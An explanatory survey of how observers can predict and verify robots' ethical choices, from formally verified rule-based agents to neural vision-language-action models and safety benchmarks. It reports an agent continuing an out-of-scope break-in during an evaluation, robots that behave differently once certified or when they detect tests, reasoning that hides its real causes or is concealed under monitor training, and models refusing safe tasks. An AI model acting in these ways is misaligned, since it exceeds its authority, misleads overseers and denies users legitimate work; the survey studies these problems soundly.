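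Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper shows that a forecasting service cannot be infallible if it must always answer yes or no and any robot can ask it for its own forecast before choosing an action. Some possible robot will act against its forecast. This holds even when memory is finite. But the service could be right about every robot that has no access to its forecasts.

The second theorem of 2022 applies to certificates. If robots can find out that they have passed, no authority can promise that a finite yes-or-no test will correctly identify which of all possible robots will always obey the rule. A robot needs only one bit of memory to record that it has passed and behave differently from then on. The authority could find the line of code that does this by reading the program, but it would then have to be free to refuse a certificate to a robot that has not yet done anything wrong and might never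 do anything wrong if left uncertified.

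## What has been proved about particular robots?

Most proofs about the ethical choices of particular robots depend on a restricted design, in which one small component makes the important choices and the rest of the robot carries them out. Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster set out this approach in 2013. In their account, a robot has three layers. The lowest is the hardware, such as motors and sensors. The middle layer is control software, such as an autopilot, which keeps the machine on course by reacting continuously to exact sensor values. The top layer is a "rational agent", a program that selects what to do next and has an explicit reason for each choice.

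Programmers usually write such an agent in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. A belief is a stored statement, such as "the brakes have failed", which may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans, each of which applies only when the agent has certain goals and beliefs. In one of Fisher's examples, an agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, so it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

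This design helps the observer because the agent rarely uses exact sensor values. The control software alerts it when a value crosses a threshold, so the agent works with yes-or-no statements. The toy trolley controller had 2,048 combinations of sensor reading and counter value. A separate agent for the trolley would need only four beliefs: somebody is ahead, the brakes respond, the side track has fewer people, and the trolley may still use the switch. Four beliefs allow at most 16 combinations, however many people the tracks could hold. However, something outside the agent must then compare the two tracks, and a proof about the agent won't reveal a mistake in that comparison.

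With so few states, a model checker can examine everything the agent could do. Many model checkers need somebody to first write a simplified model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. Fisher, Dennis and Webster used AJPF, a tool that runs the agent's own program through all its possible executions and outputs any that break the required property. They let the agent's surroundings behave in any way during the check, so the result doesn't depend on predicting what the sensors will report.

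### The robot that rescues "humans" from a hole

One robot has been both tested in physical trials and analysed in formal proofs. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes trials with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had to cross an arena to a goal without entering a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, so A could save it only by getting in its way.

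A's choices came from a consequence engine, a program that simulates each action open to the robot and predicts what would happen to everyone nearby. Twice a second, it could simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future. In the basic design, the engine scores each outcome for danger, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Winfield and colleagues gave this example:

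| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, although two other moves would have kept it perfectly safe. The program on the real robot used a weighted sum for the same purpose, with one term drawing A towards its goal and a stronger one drawing it towards any robot in danger.

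On its own, the robot A always avoided the hole. With one "human", H, in the arena, A rescued H in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", H2, and started both heading towards the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. It saved neither in the remaining runs, about 14.

They attribute the failures to indecision. The engine favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to rescue both at once and missed both. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, a blog post about the experiment, described one of these runs as "really great dithering". The successes were due to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to H or H2 first, and A set off to save that one. Sometimes A then had time to reach the other as well.

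An observer who had read A's program could have predicted that A would head for a robot in danger. To predict which one it would save, if any, the observer would have needed to know the starting positions and times more precisely than the experimenters could control them. The program had no rule for choosing between two robots equally in need of rescue. A's controller also kept no record of earlier choices, so A could abandon a rescue it had begun.

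### A verified version of the rescue

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a separate component that AJPF could check. They had to rewrite the robot's Python program in Java and replace the physical arena with a world with finitely many states. Their proofs therefore apply to the new version, not to the program that drove the e-pucks.

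The new engine filters actions instead of adding up weighted scores. It has a ranked list of those who could be harmed, with humans first and the robot second. For a set of available actions $A$, let $D_h(a)$ be the total danger of action $a$ to group $h$. The filter for that group keeps only the least dangerous actions:

$$F_h(A) = \{\, a \in A : D_h(a) \le D_h(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A \,\}$$

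The engine applies the filter for humans, and then applies the filter for robots to whatever is left:

$$F_{\text{robot}}(F_{\text{human}}(A))$$

If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. In the example above, the filter for humans leaves only "ahead right", which has a danger of 4 while the others have 10, so the danger to the robot makes no difference. If every move were equally safe for the human, that filter would keep them all, and the filter for robots would then remove the ones that put the robot at risk. No gain for the robot or its task can make up for more danger to a human. A weighted sum guarantees this only if the programmer has chosen suitable weights.

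The simplified world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. In each time step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in this model one of them sometimes does. In some situations the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall, so the robot would fall in before reaching the human. Every move is equally bad for the human, so the filter for humans rules out no moves and the robot protects itself.

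Dennis and colleagues proved a narrower claim for each of the two humans. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it will never afterwards believe that this human has fallen into the hole. They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls in and human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

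They also verified the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each action have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ cases in total, and AJPF covered them all. The engine selects an action that would let a human fall only if every other action would too. It selects an action that would make the robot fall only if each alternative would also make the robot fall, or would make a human fall or collide with something. These results hold wherever the hole is, but an observer cannot learn from them how often anybody will fall in.

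### Why human 2 was the one at risk

The robot's engine treats the humans as a single group and cannot rank one above the other, so the robot had no preference for human 1. An observer who saw only the two probabilities, 0% and 72%, might wrongly conclude that it preferred human 1.

Dennis and colleagues were surprised that the narrower claim held for both humans. They had expected that when both moved towards the hole at once, the robot would have to choose one and abandon the other. This never happened, because of the order of the moves. The robot could not detect that a human was in danger until that human had taken a step. By then the robot had made its own first move, always to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole then lay between the robot and human 2, so the robot could reach only human 1. The results would have been different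 if the robot had chosen at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole.

So a detail of route planning that nobody intended as an ethical choice put all the risk on human 2. An observer could not have found this pattern by reading only the ethical rules. Watching a thousand runs would have been enough to predict the outcome, but the observer might still have misunderstood the reason for it. A regulator might still object to the pattern, since human 2 is in the same danger whether the cause is geometry or an ethical rule.

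The move to the far corner also shows the effect of a limitation that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. The engine predicts the consequences of one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave only harmful ones later.

In the grid, the robot always saves at least one human and saves both about 28% of the time. In the physical trials, it saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude environment, and partly to the different way the humans moved. A robot in the grid can reach any square in a single step, so it cannot turn back halfway. In the arena it could, and this dithering ruined 14 of the 33 runs. The proof about the engine would not have ruled out dithering there, because a robot could take one of the best available actions every half second and still alternate between two people and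 save neither.

### An aircraft that breaks the least serious rule

A robot in a more complicated setting has to weigh many kinds of rules. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent for an unmanned aircraft, using scenarios they had developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They assumed that the aircraft's ordinary plans obeyed the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. If no ordinary plan applies, or if one has failed, the agent requests new routes from a separate planner. The planner labels each route with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, which depends on the phase of flight and is higher for more serious violations.

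The agent compares two plans by counting their violations at the rank of the most serious concern that either would violate. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is better. If the counts are equal, the agent compares the plans at the next rank down, and so on.

In one scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. Damage to the unmanned aircraft itself has rank 1, hitting airport equipment rank 2, hitting a person rank 3, and hitting a manned aircraft rank 4. The planner labels a left turn with ranks 1 and 2, a right turn with 1 and 3, and going straight on with 4, so the agent turns left.

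In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can find no safe place to land:

| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

Landing in the field with people is the worst option because it violates a concern of rank 5. The other two options are equal at rank 4, but landing among the power lines also violates a concern of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

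Dennis and colleagues verified the agent's choices in a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. A left turn breaks the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing also risks such a collision, may hit something on the ground and breaks a rule against low flying. AJPF examined every order in which the aircraft might try these plans and fail, allowing for the intruder to appear or vanish at any moment. Each property took under half a minute to check and involved only 54 states.

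The properties established that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one that is at least as serious. This does not quite prove that the agent always picks the best plan. For example, if the left turn had failed and the agent chose the emergency landing over a return to base, all the verified properties would still hold, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, the most serious concern. Yet the landing would also violate two further concerns for no benefit. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Their journal article *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

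The proof covers only the options available to the aircraft, so if the planner overlooks an empty field, the aircraft will land on the road and the proof will still be valid. Dennis and Fisher (2018) observed in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that most systems of this kind could only veto or rank actions that other software proposed. They argued that an ethical component should also be able to suggest its own actions.

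Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built such a component as a separate layer on top of a robot's control software. Like the original consequence engine, it predicts outcomes by simulation, but it can also generate alternatives if the controller's options are not good enough. They wrote its reasoning part in the BDI style, which let them log its reasoning and check it with AJPF. They tested the layer on humanoid NAO robots, one of which played the human. A layer like this makes the robot less likely to miss a good option, but the proof covers only the options the layer evaluates.

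### Rules written by lawyers and ethicists

The engineers who built these systems also chose the ethical rules. A group at the University of York developed a language in which other specialists can write such rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the language and applies it to designs for a firefighting drone and a robot that helps a disabled person dress.

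Each rule names an event and a required response, often with a deadline. It may add exceptions that begin with "unless", each of which overrides what comes before it. For example, the dressing robot must open the curtains within a minute when the user asks. If the user is not properly dressed, it must refuse. But if the user is also highly distressed, it must open the curtains anyway.

A program translates the rules into a form that a model checker can analyse, and the checker looks for conflicts between each pair of rules that could affect each other. One rule might require the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cool. Another might forbid it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The checker found a sequence of events that makes it impossible to obey both. The battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and 47 seconds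 after that the drone reaches its deadline for flying home while it is still forbidden to do so.

This check can be run on the rules alone, without a robot. It would be useful for the care robot, which has one duty to keep a patient's confidence and another to report every risk to the nurse. If somebody wrote these duties, with deadlines, in the York language, the checker could find the conflict long before a patient refused her antibiotics. The people responsible could then add an "unless" to one of the rules, but the checker could not determine which one.

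Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five specialists, with backgrounds in law, ethics, psychology and engineering, to write rules for the two machines, and added some rules of their own.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
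| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

They checked so few rules against the designs because many of the others involved abilities that the specialists had imagined for future versions. One rule requires the drone to fly home when its battery is critical, unless somebody is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit, in which case it must sound the alarm. The drone failed this rule because its design sent it home without checking again whether anybody was there.

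The dressing robot's failure is harder to judge. Under one rule, if an attempt at dressing breaks off, the robot has two minutes to agree with the user on another attempt before it may call for support. The engineers also required that, if the user falls and consents to a call, the call must go through within one minute. The model checker found that the robot cannot meet both requirements if the user has fallen and the dressing breaks off while the robot is calling for help. An expert thought the one-minute limit too strict, so the engineers had to relax it. Another expert might have said that somebody who has fallen should not wait for help because of a rule about dressing, and changed that rule instead, which would also have passed the check.

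Checking the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues found that longer deadlines can make analyzing the rules much slower, because the checker counts time in seconds and the robot's measurements may change at every step. When they made every deadline in the 21 rules eight times as long, the search for redundant rules did not finish within six hours.

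### What the proofs take for granted

Fisher, Dennis and Webster stated that their guarantees cover an autonomous system's decisions, not their effects. They wanted to prove that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be dangerous. If such an agent causes harm, it must be because its information was wrong or incomplete. They compared this to how we judge people, whom we regard as acting safely if they competently make the safest choice they can with the information they have.

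The proof does little for a person hidden from the trolley's sensors by fog, because even a verified agent would keep going. But it helps an investigator, who can rule out one possible cause of the accident and concentrate on the sensors.

The case studies gave the robots unusually good information. In Winfield's experiment, a camera-based tracking system supplied every robot's position, and the programmers had put the arena and the hole into the simulator beforehand. In the aircraft study, the planner's labels were correct because the researchers had written them by hand for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher found the same pattern in other work. For instance, the roboticist Ronald Arkin assumed in his work on an ethical governor for military robots that the robot could distinguish targets accurately.

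Physical machines can also differ from the models used in a proof. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had formalised 20 requirements. Tests with real hardware exposed problems with requirements that had seemed to be met in simulation.

A proof also takes the ethical code as given. The abridged program that Dennis and colleagues printed for the aircraft's brake failure lists the ranks in the opposite order from their text, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. This is presumably a mistake in the listing, since they report that the agent turned left. But an agent that used those numbers and treated higher ranks as more serious would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and a proof that it followed its policy would still succeed.

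### From checking programs to deriving them

Farrell and colleagues report on a workshop of about 30 specialists and describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. They note that most robots in use today work under heavy restrictions, such as a fenced site, a narrow task or little contact with the public. They consider many of these restrictions sensible because they make safe deployment and certification possible.

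One method they recommend is to give each component of a robot an assumption and a guarantee. The trolley's camera might guarantee a correct count of the people on each track, assuming that visibility is at least 100 metres. The agent might guarantee never to turn onto the busier track, assuming that the counts are correct. Together, these show that the trolley will not turn onto the busier track when visibility is at least 100 metres. The stated assumptions also make clear that the proof does not cover fog that reduces visibility below that distance.

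Researchers have not settled how to combine evidence of different strengths. An engineer can prove that the agent meets its guarantee, but usually has to test whether the camera meets its own. Trials without a miscount can only put an upper bound on the camera's error rate, so the engineer can't claim certainty for the trolley as a whole from the proof about the agent.

Farrell and colleagues also discuss correct-by-construction synthesis, in which an algorithm derives the decision-making component from the rule, so nobody has to write the component and then check it. In the rescue grid, the algorithm could start by marking every arrangement in which a human is in the hole. It would then mark every arrangement from which no move is certain to avoid a marked one, and repeat this step until there is nothing more to mark. The finished controller would allow only moves that are certain to avoid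 the marked arrangements.

A controller derived in this way looks as many steps ahead as necessary. If another first move would have kept both humans safe, the controller would never have gone to the far corner. If no such move exists, the starting arrangement is marked, and the engineer learns that no program could guarantee both humans' safety in that grid. The result still depends on the accuracy of the grid and the choice of rule, and the number of arrangements grows rapidly in a more realistic world.

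In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit ethical properties throughout an AI system's development and when it acts. Their demonstration is a short C program that compares proposed actions. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for telling the truth and 40 for privacy. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions differ and ranks the action with fewer violations there higher. It needs no special rule permitting lies that save a life. If an attacker asks where somebody is, a lie violates only truthfulness, while the truth endangers a life, so the program ranks the lie higher but still records it as a violation.

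The program would tell the nurse about the patient who skips her antibiotics if staying silent counted as causing serious harm. Otherwise, it would respect her privacy. The decision depends on a single yes-or-no entry that another part of the system must supply. Drechsler and Plump accept that a formally correct decision may be inappropriate if the system's description of the situation is wrong.

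They also allow strict rules, which take precedence over every priority. Their example is a ban on discrimination, in a case where obeying it causes only a minor inconvenience. But if one action discriminates and the alternative endangers somebody's life, the program still selects the alternative. An observer can discover this by reading a few lines of code, and a community that disagrees can change the table.

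If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice, so that a human can decide or somebody can add a property. This seems right when the trolley's brakes fail with one person on each track. But the program would give the same answer with five people on one track and one on the other, because it records only whether an action endangers human life, not how many lives. The aircraft agent would also rank these options as equal, because it registers only that a plan might hit people. The 2015 rescue engine adds up the danger to all the humans, so it would turn the trolley towards the one person. An engineer could prove that each of these three designs follows its rules, but an observer would still need to know which design the trolley used to predict what it would do.

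All these proofs rely on a decision-making component that people can read. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic, with current techniques, to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. They suggest placing formal guarantees around the model instead, for example on which tools it may use and which actions need a human's authorisation.

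## What can an observer learn when the program is a neural network?

Many newer robots use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples, to turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. These robots have no decision-making component that people can read.

### From camera images to movements

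*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2026), describes a VLA that the company built for several kinds of robot. It can operate an espresso machine, and it folded T-shirts with a robot for which its training data included no laundry tasks. The network has about five billion learned numbers, called weights. About four billion belong to a model that processes images and text, which the company adapted from Google's Gemma 3, and another 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements.

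The network receives recent images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt, and returns a short series of movement commands. *CLIFT* (2026) describes one humanoid robot whose network receives images from two head cameras and data on the body's posture, and returns 1.6 seconds of movement. The network plans again only when those 1.6 seconds are over, so if a child runs into the room just after they begin, the robot's current plan doesn't account for the child.

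In training, the company adjusted the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)\right]$$

Here $a$ is a recorded movement, $o$ is what the robot had sensed, and $C$ is the prompt. The formula doesn't refer to duties or harm. If the robot is careful around people, that care comes from the recordings and from the earlier training on images and text.

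Some of the recordings show failures and clumsy attempts. The company labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and included these labels in the prompt so that an operator can later ask for high quality and no mistakes. The prompt may also name the next step, such as "open the fridge door". An observer who has every weight but doesn't know the prompt may predict the wrong movement, just as a reader of the toy trolley's code may if they don't know the value of `moves`.

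*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model talks with people and plans the steps, and a VLA carries them out. In a care robot built this way, the reasoning model would determine whether the robot tells the nurse about the missed antibiotics, and the VLA would move the robot to the nurse's office.

Chance also affects the movement. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, connected a model with 552 billion weights to an action component that starts from random numbers $\varepsilon$ and turns them into a movement in four steps:

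$$a = f_\theta(o, C, \varepsilon)$$

Ai and colleagues use the same method, called flow matching, because it can reproduce several ways of doing a task. Suppose half of the human demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right. A network that averaged their movements would drive into the obstacle. With flow matching, a network can steer either left or right, and the random numbers determine which. If demonstrators disagreed about a dilemma, the robot's choice could also depend on chance.

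### What there is to read

Suppose an engineer replaces the toy trolley's comparison of the two tracks with a single artificial neuron and trains it on examples. With the brakes failed, it might learn to turn whenever

$$0.9 \times \text{ahead} - \text{side} > 0$$

An observer can use school algebra to find the fault in this program. With up to nine people ahead, the trolley turns whenever the side track has fewer. With ten ahead and nine on the side track, the result is exactly 0, so the trolley goes straight and kills one more person than it would have by turning.

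The network in *π0.7* also consists largely of multiplications and additions, but its visual inputs are pixels, and an observer can't expect any single weight to represent the number of people in view. The code that runs the network is short and would be the same if training had produced a robot that pushed people over, so an observer could read all of it and learn nothing about how the robot treats people.

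An observer can still predict a single action by running a copy of the network with the same images, prompt and random numbers. The large model in *ScaleVLA* takes about 216 milliseconds to produce that prediction on four specialised processors. But the result holds only for those inputs, and behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another. The same system succeeded in 96.1% of simulated table-top tasks, but in only 45.1% when Yu and colleagues changed the objects or the surroundings. The toy controller's code gave the observer conditional statements that covered every case. To get anything similar from a network, the observer needs either a proof about its behaviour or an understanding of how it works inside.

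### Proofs about networks

Engineers have proved properties of small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked a set of experimental networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 neurons connected by about 13,000 weights. The researchers proved, for example, that within a stated range of distances the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The network in *π0.7* has almost 400,000 times as many weights.

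In networks of this type, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once you know which neurons output 0, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But with 300 neurons, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible patterns of which neurons output 0. Verification tools rule out large groups of patterns at once, but how well this works depends on the network.

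Großmann reports that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. An observer who has a harmful input can confirm the harm with a single run, but no known tractable method always finds such an input or rules it out.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and most VLAs, may be even harder to verify. For one simplified type of transformer, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. Computer scientists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems are intractable, but only believe this of NP-complete ones. These are worst-case results, so a particular network could still be easy to check. Verifying a single action of a VLA with a fixed number of input pixels is decidable, but it may take too much time or memory to be practical.

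Even with unlimited computing power, the observer would have to state exactly what to prove. "Straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody has a formula for all the camera images that show five people on a track. Researchers who verify image networks therefore usually prove a narrower property called robustness, which means that changing every pixel in one particular photograph by up to, say, 1% would not alter the output. Tools have done this for some image classifiers with millions of weights. Such a proof could show that a trolley stops for the five people in one photograph even if the camera adds a little noise. It would not cover the same five people standing a metre further to the left, or in the rain.

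### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. One of their tools is a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict a fact about the situation, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. Researchers fit the formula to numbers recorded in many situations. If it also works in new situations, the network holds that information, though it may not use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can change the numbers while the network is running, which they call steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

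Both methods have had some success with robots. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that researchers had used steering to change a robot's speed and the height of its movements, and probes to read spatial relations between objects. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) is an early example of the steering work. Other groups use an algorithm to look for meaningful features without specifying them beforehand. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes the usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the internal values into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Even so, *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls the field "significantly underexplored".

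These results concern movement and space, and predicting a moral choice would require much more. Suppose an observer could use a probe to read from a trolley's network how many people are on each track, and found by steering that both counts affect whether the trolley turns. The observer still wouldn't know how the network weighs the counts against each other, or whether something else also matters, such as the colour of a worker's vest. In the one-neuron trolley, knowing that the neuron used both counts would not have revealed the fault, which was a weight of 0.9 that should have been 1.

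Work on language models has dealt with moral content more directly. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarises earlier findings that several open models form a broad internal representation of moral matters during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In these models, the mechanism for refusing requests comes from later training and uses only a narrow part of that representation, the part concerned with harm. So an observer who found that a model represents a certain lie as wrong could not conclude that it would refuse to tell that lie.

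### Reasoning that a model writes before it acts

Some models, such as the robot model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) said that these explanations make the model's decisions more transparent. The network in *ScaleVLA* produces no text because Yu and colleagues take its internal values before they reach the part that would generate it.

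The text a model writes is most useful to an observer when another component acts on it. If a care robot's planner writes "go to the nurse's office and report the missed dose", the observer has good reason to expect the robot to do so, although the VLA may fail to carry out the instruction. Reasoning that a model writes only for its own use is weaker evidence, because it may leave out something that influenced the choice.

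In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a language model's written reasoning refers to something that changed its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not moral dilemmas, but there seems to be no comparable figure for robots facing moral dilemmas.

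Written reasoning can still give an observer a clear warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Großmann quotes one agent, which wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue". Anybody who had read this in time could have predicted that the agent would continue the attack. Großmann also cites findings that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage concealment, so developers who train models this way may make the written reasoning less informative.

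Asking a model to reason can also change its choice. Reblitz-Richardson had two small open models reason about what was at stake before they acted. Both had often acted against their own moral judgement, and reasoning brought their choices closer to it, mainly by making them follow stated rules. Reasoning made one of the models, OLMo-3, more likely to obey a written approval rule even in scenarios where obeying it would harm someone who was absent. If a manufacturer tests a robot with written reasoning and then turns the reasoning off to save time, the robot it sells may therefore choose differently from the one it tested.

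### Tests of robot models

Because these networks are hard to read, much of the evidence about their choices comes from tests. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, introduced ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's collection of questions about hazards a robot might encounter. They based some questions on hospital injury reports. For others, they used an image generator to add a danger, such as a small child next to the robot, to photographs of homes and offices. The model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable. In one example, a child is watching a recycling robot at work, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish.

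The test set has 2,273 instructions or actions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. Sermanet and colleagues also tested "constitutions", lists of rules in plain English that go into the model's prompt. With the best automatically generated constitution, the model's answers matched the human labels in 84.3% of cases. Only 188 of the labels concern ASIMOV's dilemmas, and some of those dilemmas are easy. In one, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible can either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of resources.

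The later versions test something closer to what a robot does. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test everyday knowledge, such as that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, tests a planner that controls a VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner must refuse forbidden tasks, stop the robot in an emergency, keep the VLA from attempting what it can't do, and ask a human for help when a situation is unclear.

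*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newest planner stopped a humanoid when somebody was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. However, the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work and lists healthcare and transport as examples, which excludes both the care robot and the trolley.

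Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, give more detailed figures. They tested sixteen models on 1,092 single images and 540 short sequences of images, all taken from AI-generated videos. The model had to choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, adding a precaution or calling a human. To be fully correct, it also had to identify any risk and propose a suitable next action. The results for four of the models were:

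| Model | Fully correct on single images | Fully correct on sequences | Went ahead with a harmful task (sequences) | Did not simply go ahead with a safe task (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 2.5% | 31.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B), built for robots | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

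The three general-purpose models almost never went ahead with a harmful task, so an observer could predict their refusals fairly well. Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead with none, but its true rate could still be almost 4%. That figure comes from the formula for failure-free trials and assumes 79 harmful sequences, a total that fits the published percentages.

These models did much worse when a task was acceptable but required care. In sequences that required a precaution, even when GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response and correctly identified the risk, its proposed handling failed in 27.1% of cases. Extra training on safety examples raised a small model's rate of fully correct answers on single images from 20.8% to 44.6%, but it also raised the share of safe sequences in which the model held back from 10.5% to 71.9%.

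A model with a low score can still be predictable. Cui and colleagues measured agreement with expert-approved answers, and a model that always makes the same mistake is easy to predict. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may overstate how safely those models will behave in use.

### The same dilemma in other words and settings

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may receive the same order in many wordings. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how much the wording matters. They gave nine leading language models three dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape. It can either wait or enter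 a code to intervene.

Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts and figures, combined each version with five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three dilemmas, and success in one did not predict success in another. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifted the results by up to 48 points.

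A shift of 99 points means that the model almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another. An observer could have predicted the choice nearly every time from the exact wording, but not from the facts of the case alone. If testers run a thousand trials of a care robot using one nurse's wording, the results might not hold when a colleague words the same order differently.

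*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the setting instead. It tested twelve older models on scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids. In one scene, an android can obtain information that would help protect humans, but only by shooting another android. Nine of the twelve models chose significantly differently when the dilemma came with the game's images, dialogue and story instead of as a short text. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot in 87.3% of the text trials but never in the game. Its rate fell to 64.2% when only the dialogue was added to the text, 40.2% with only images, and 17.5% with both.

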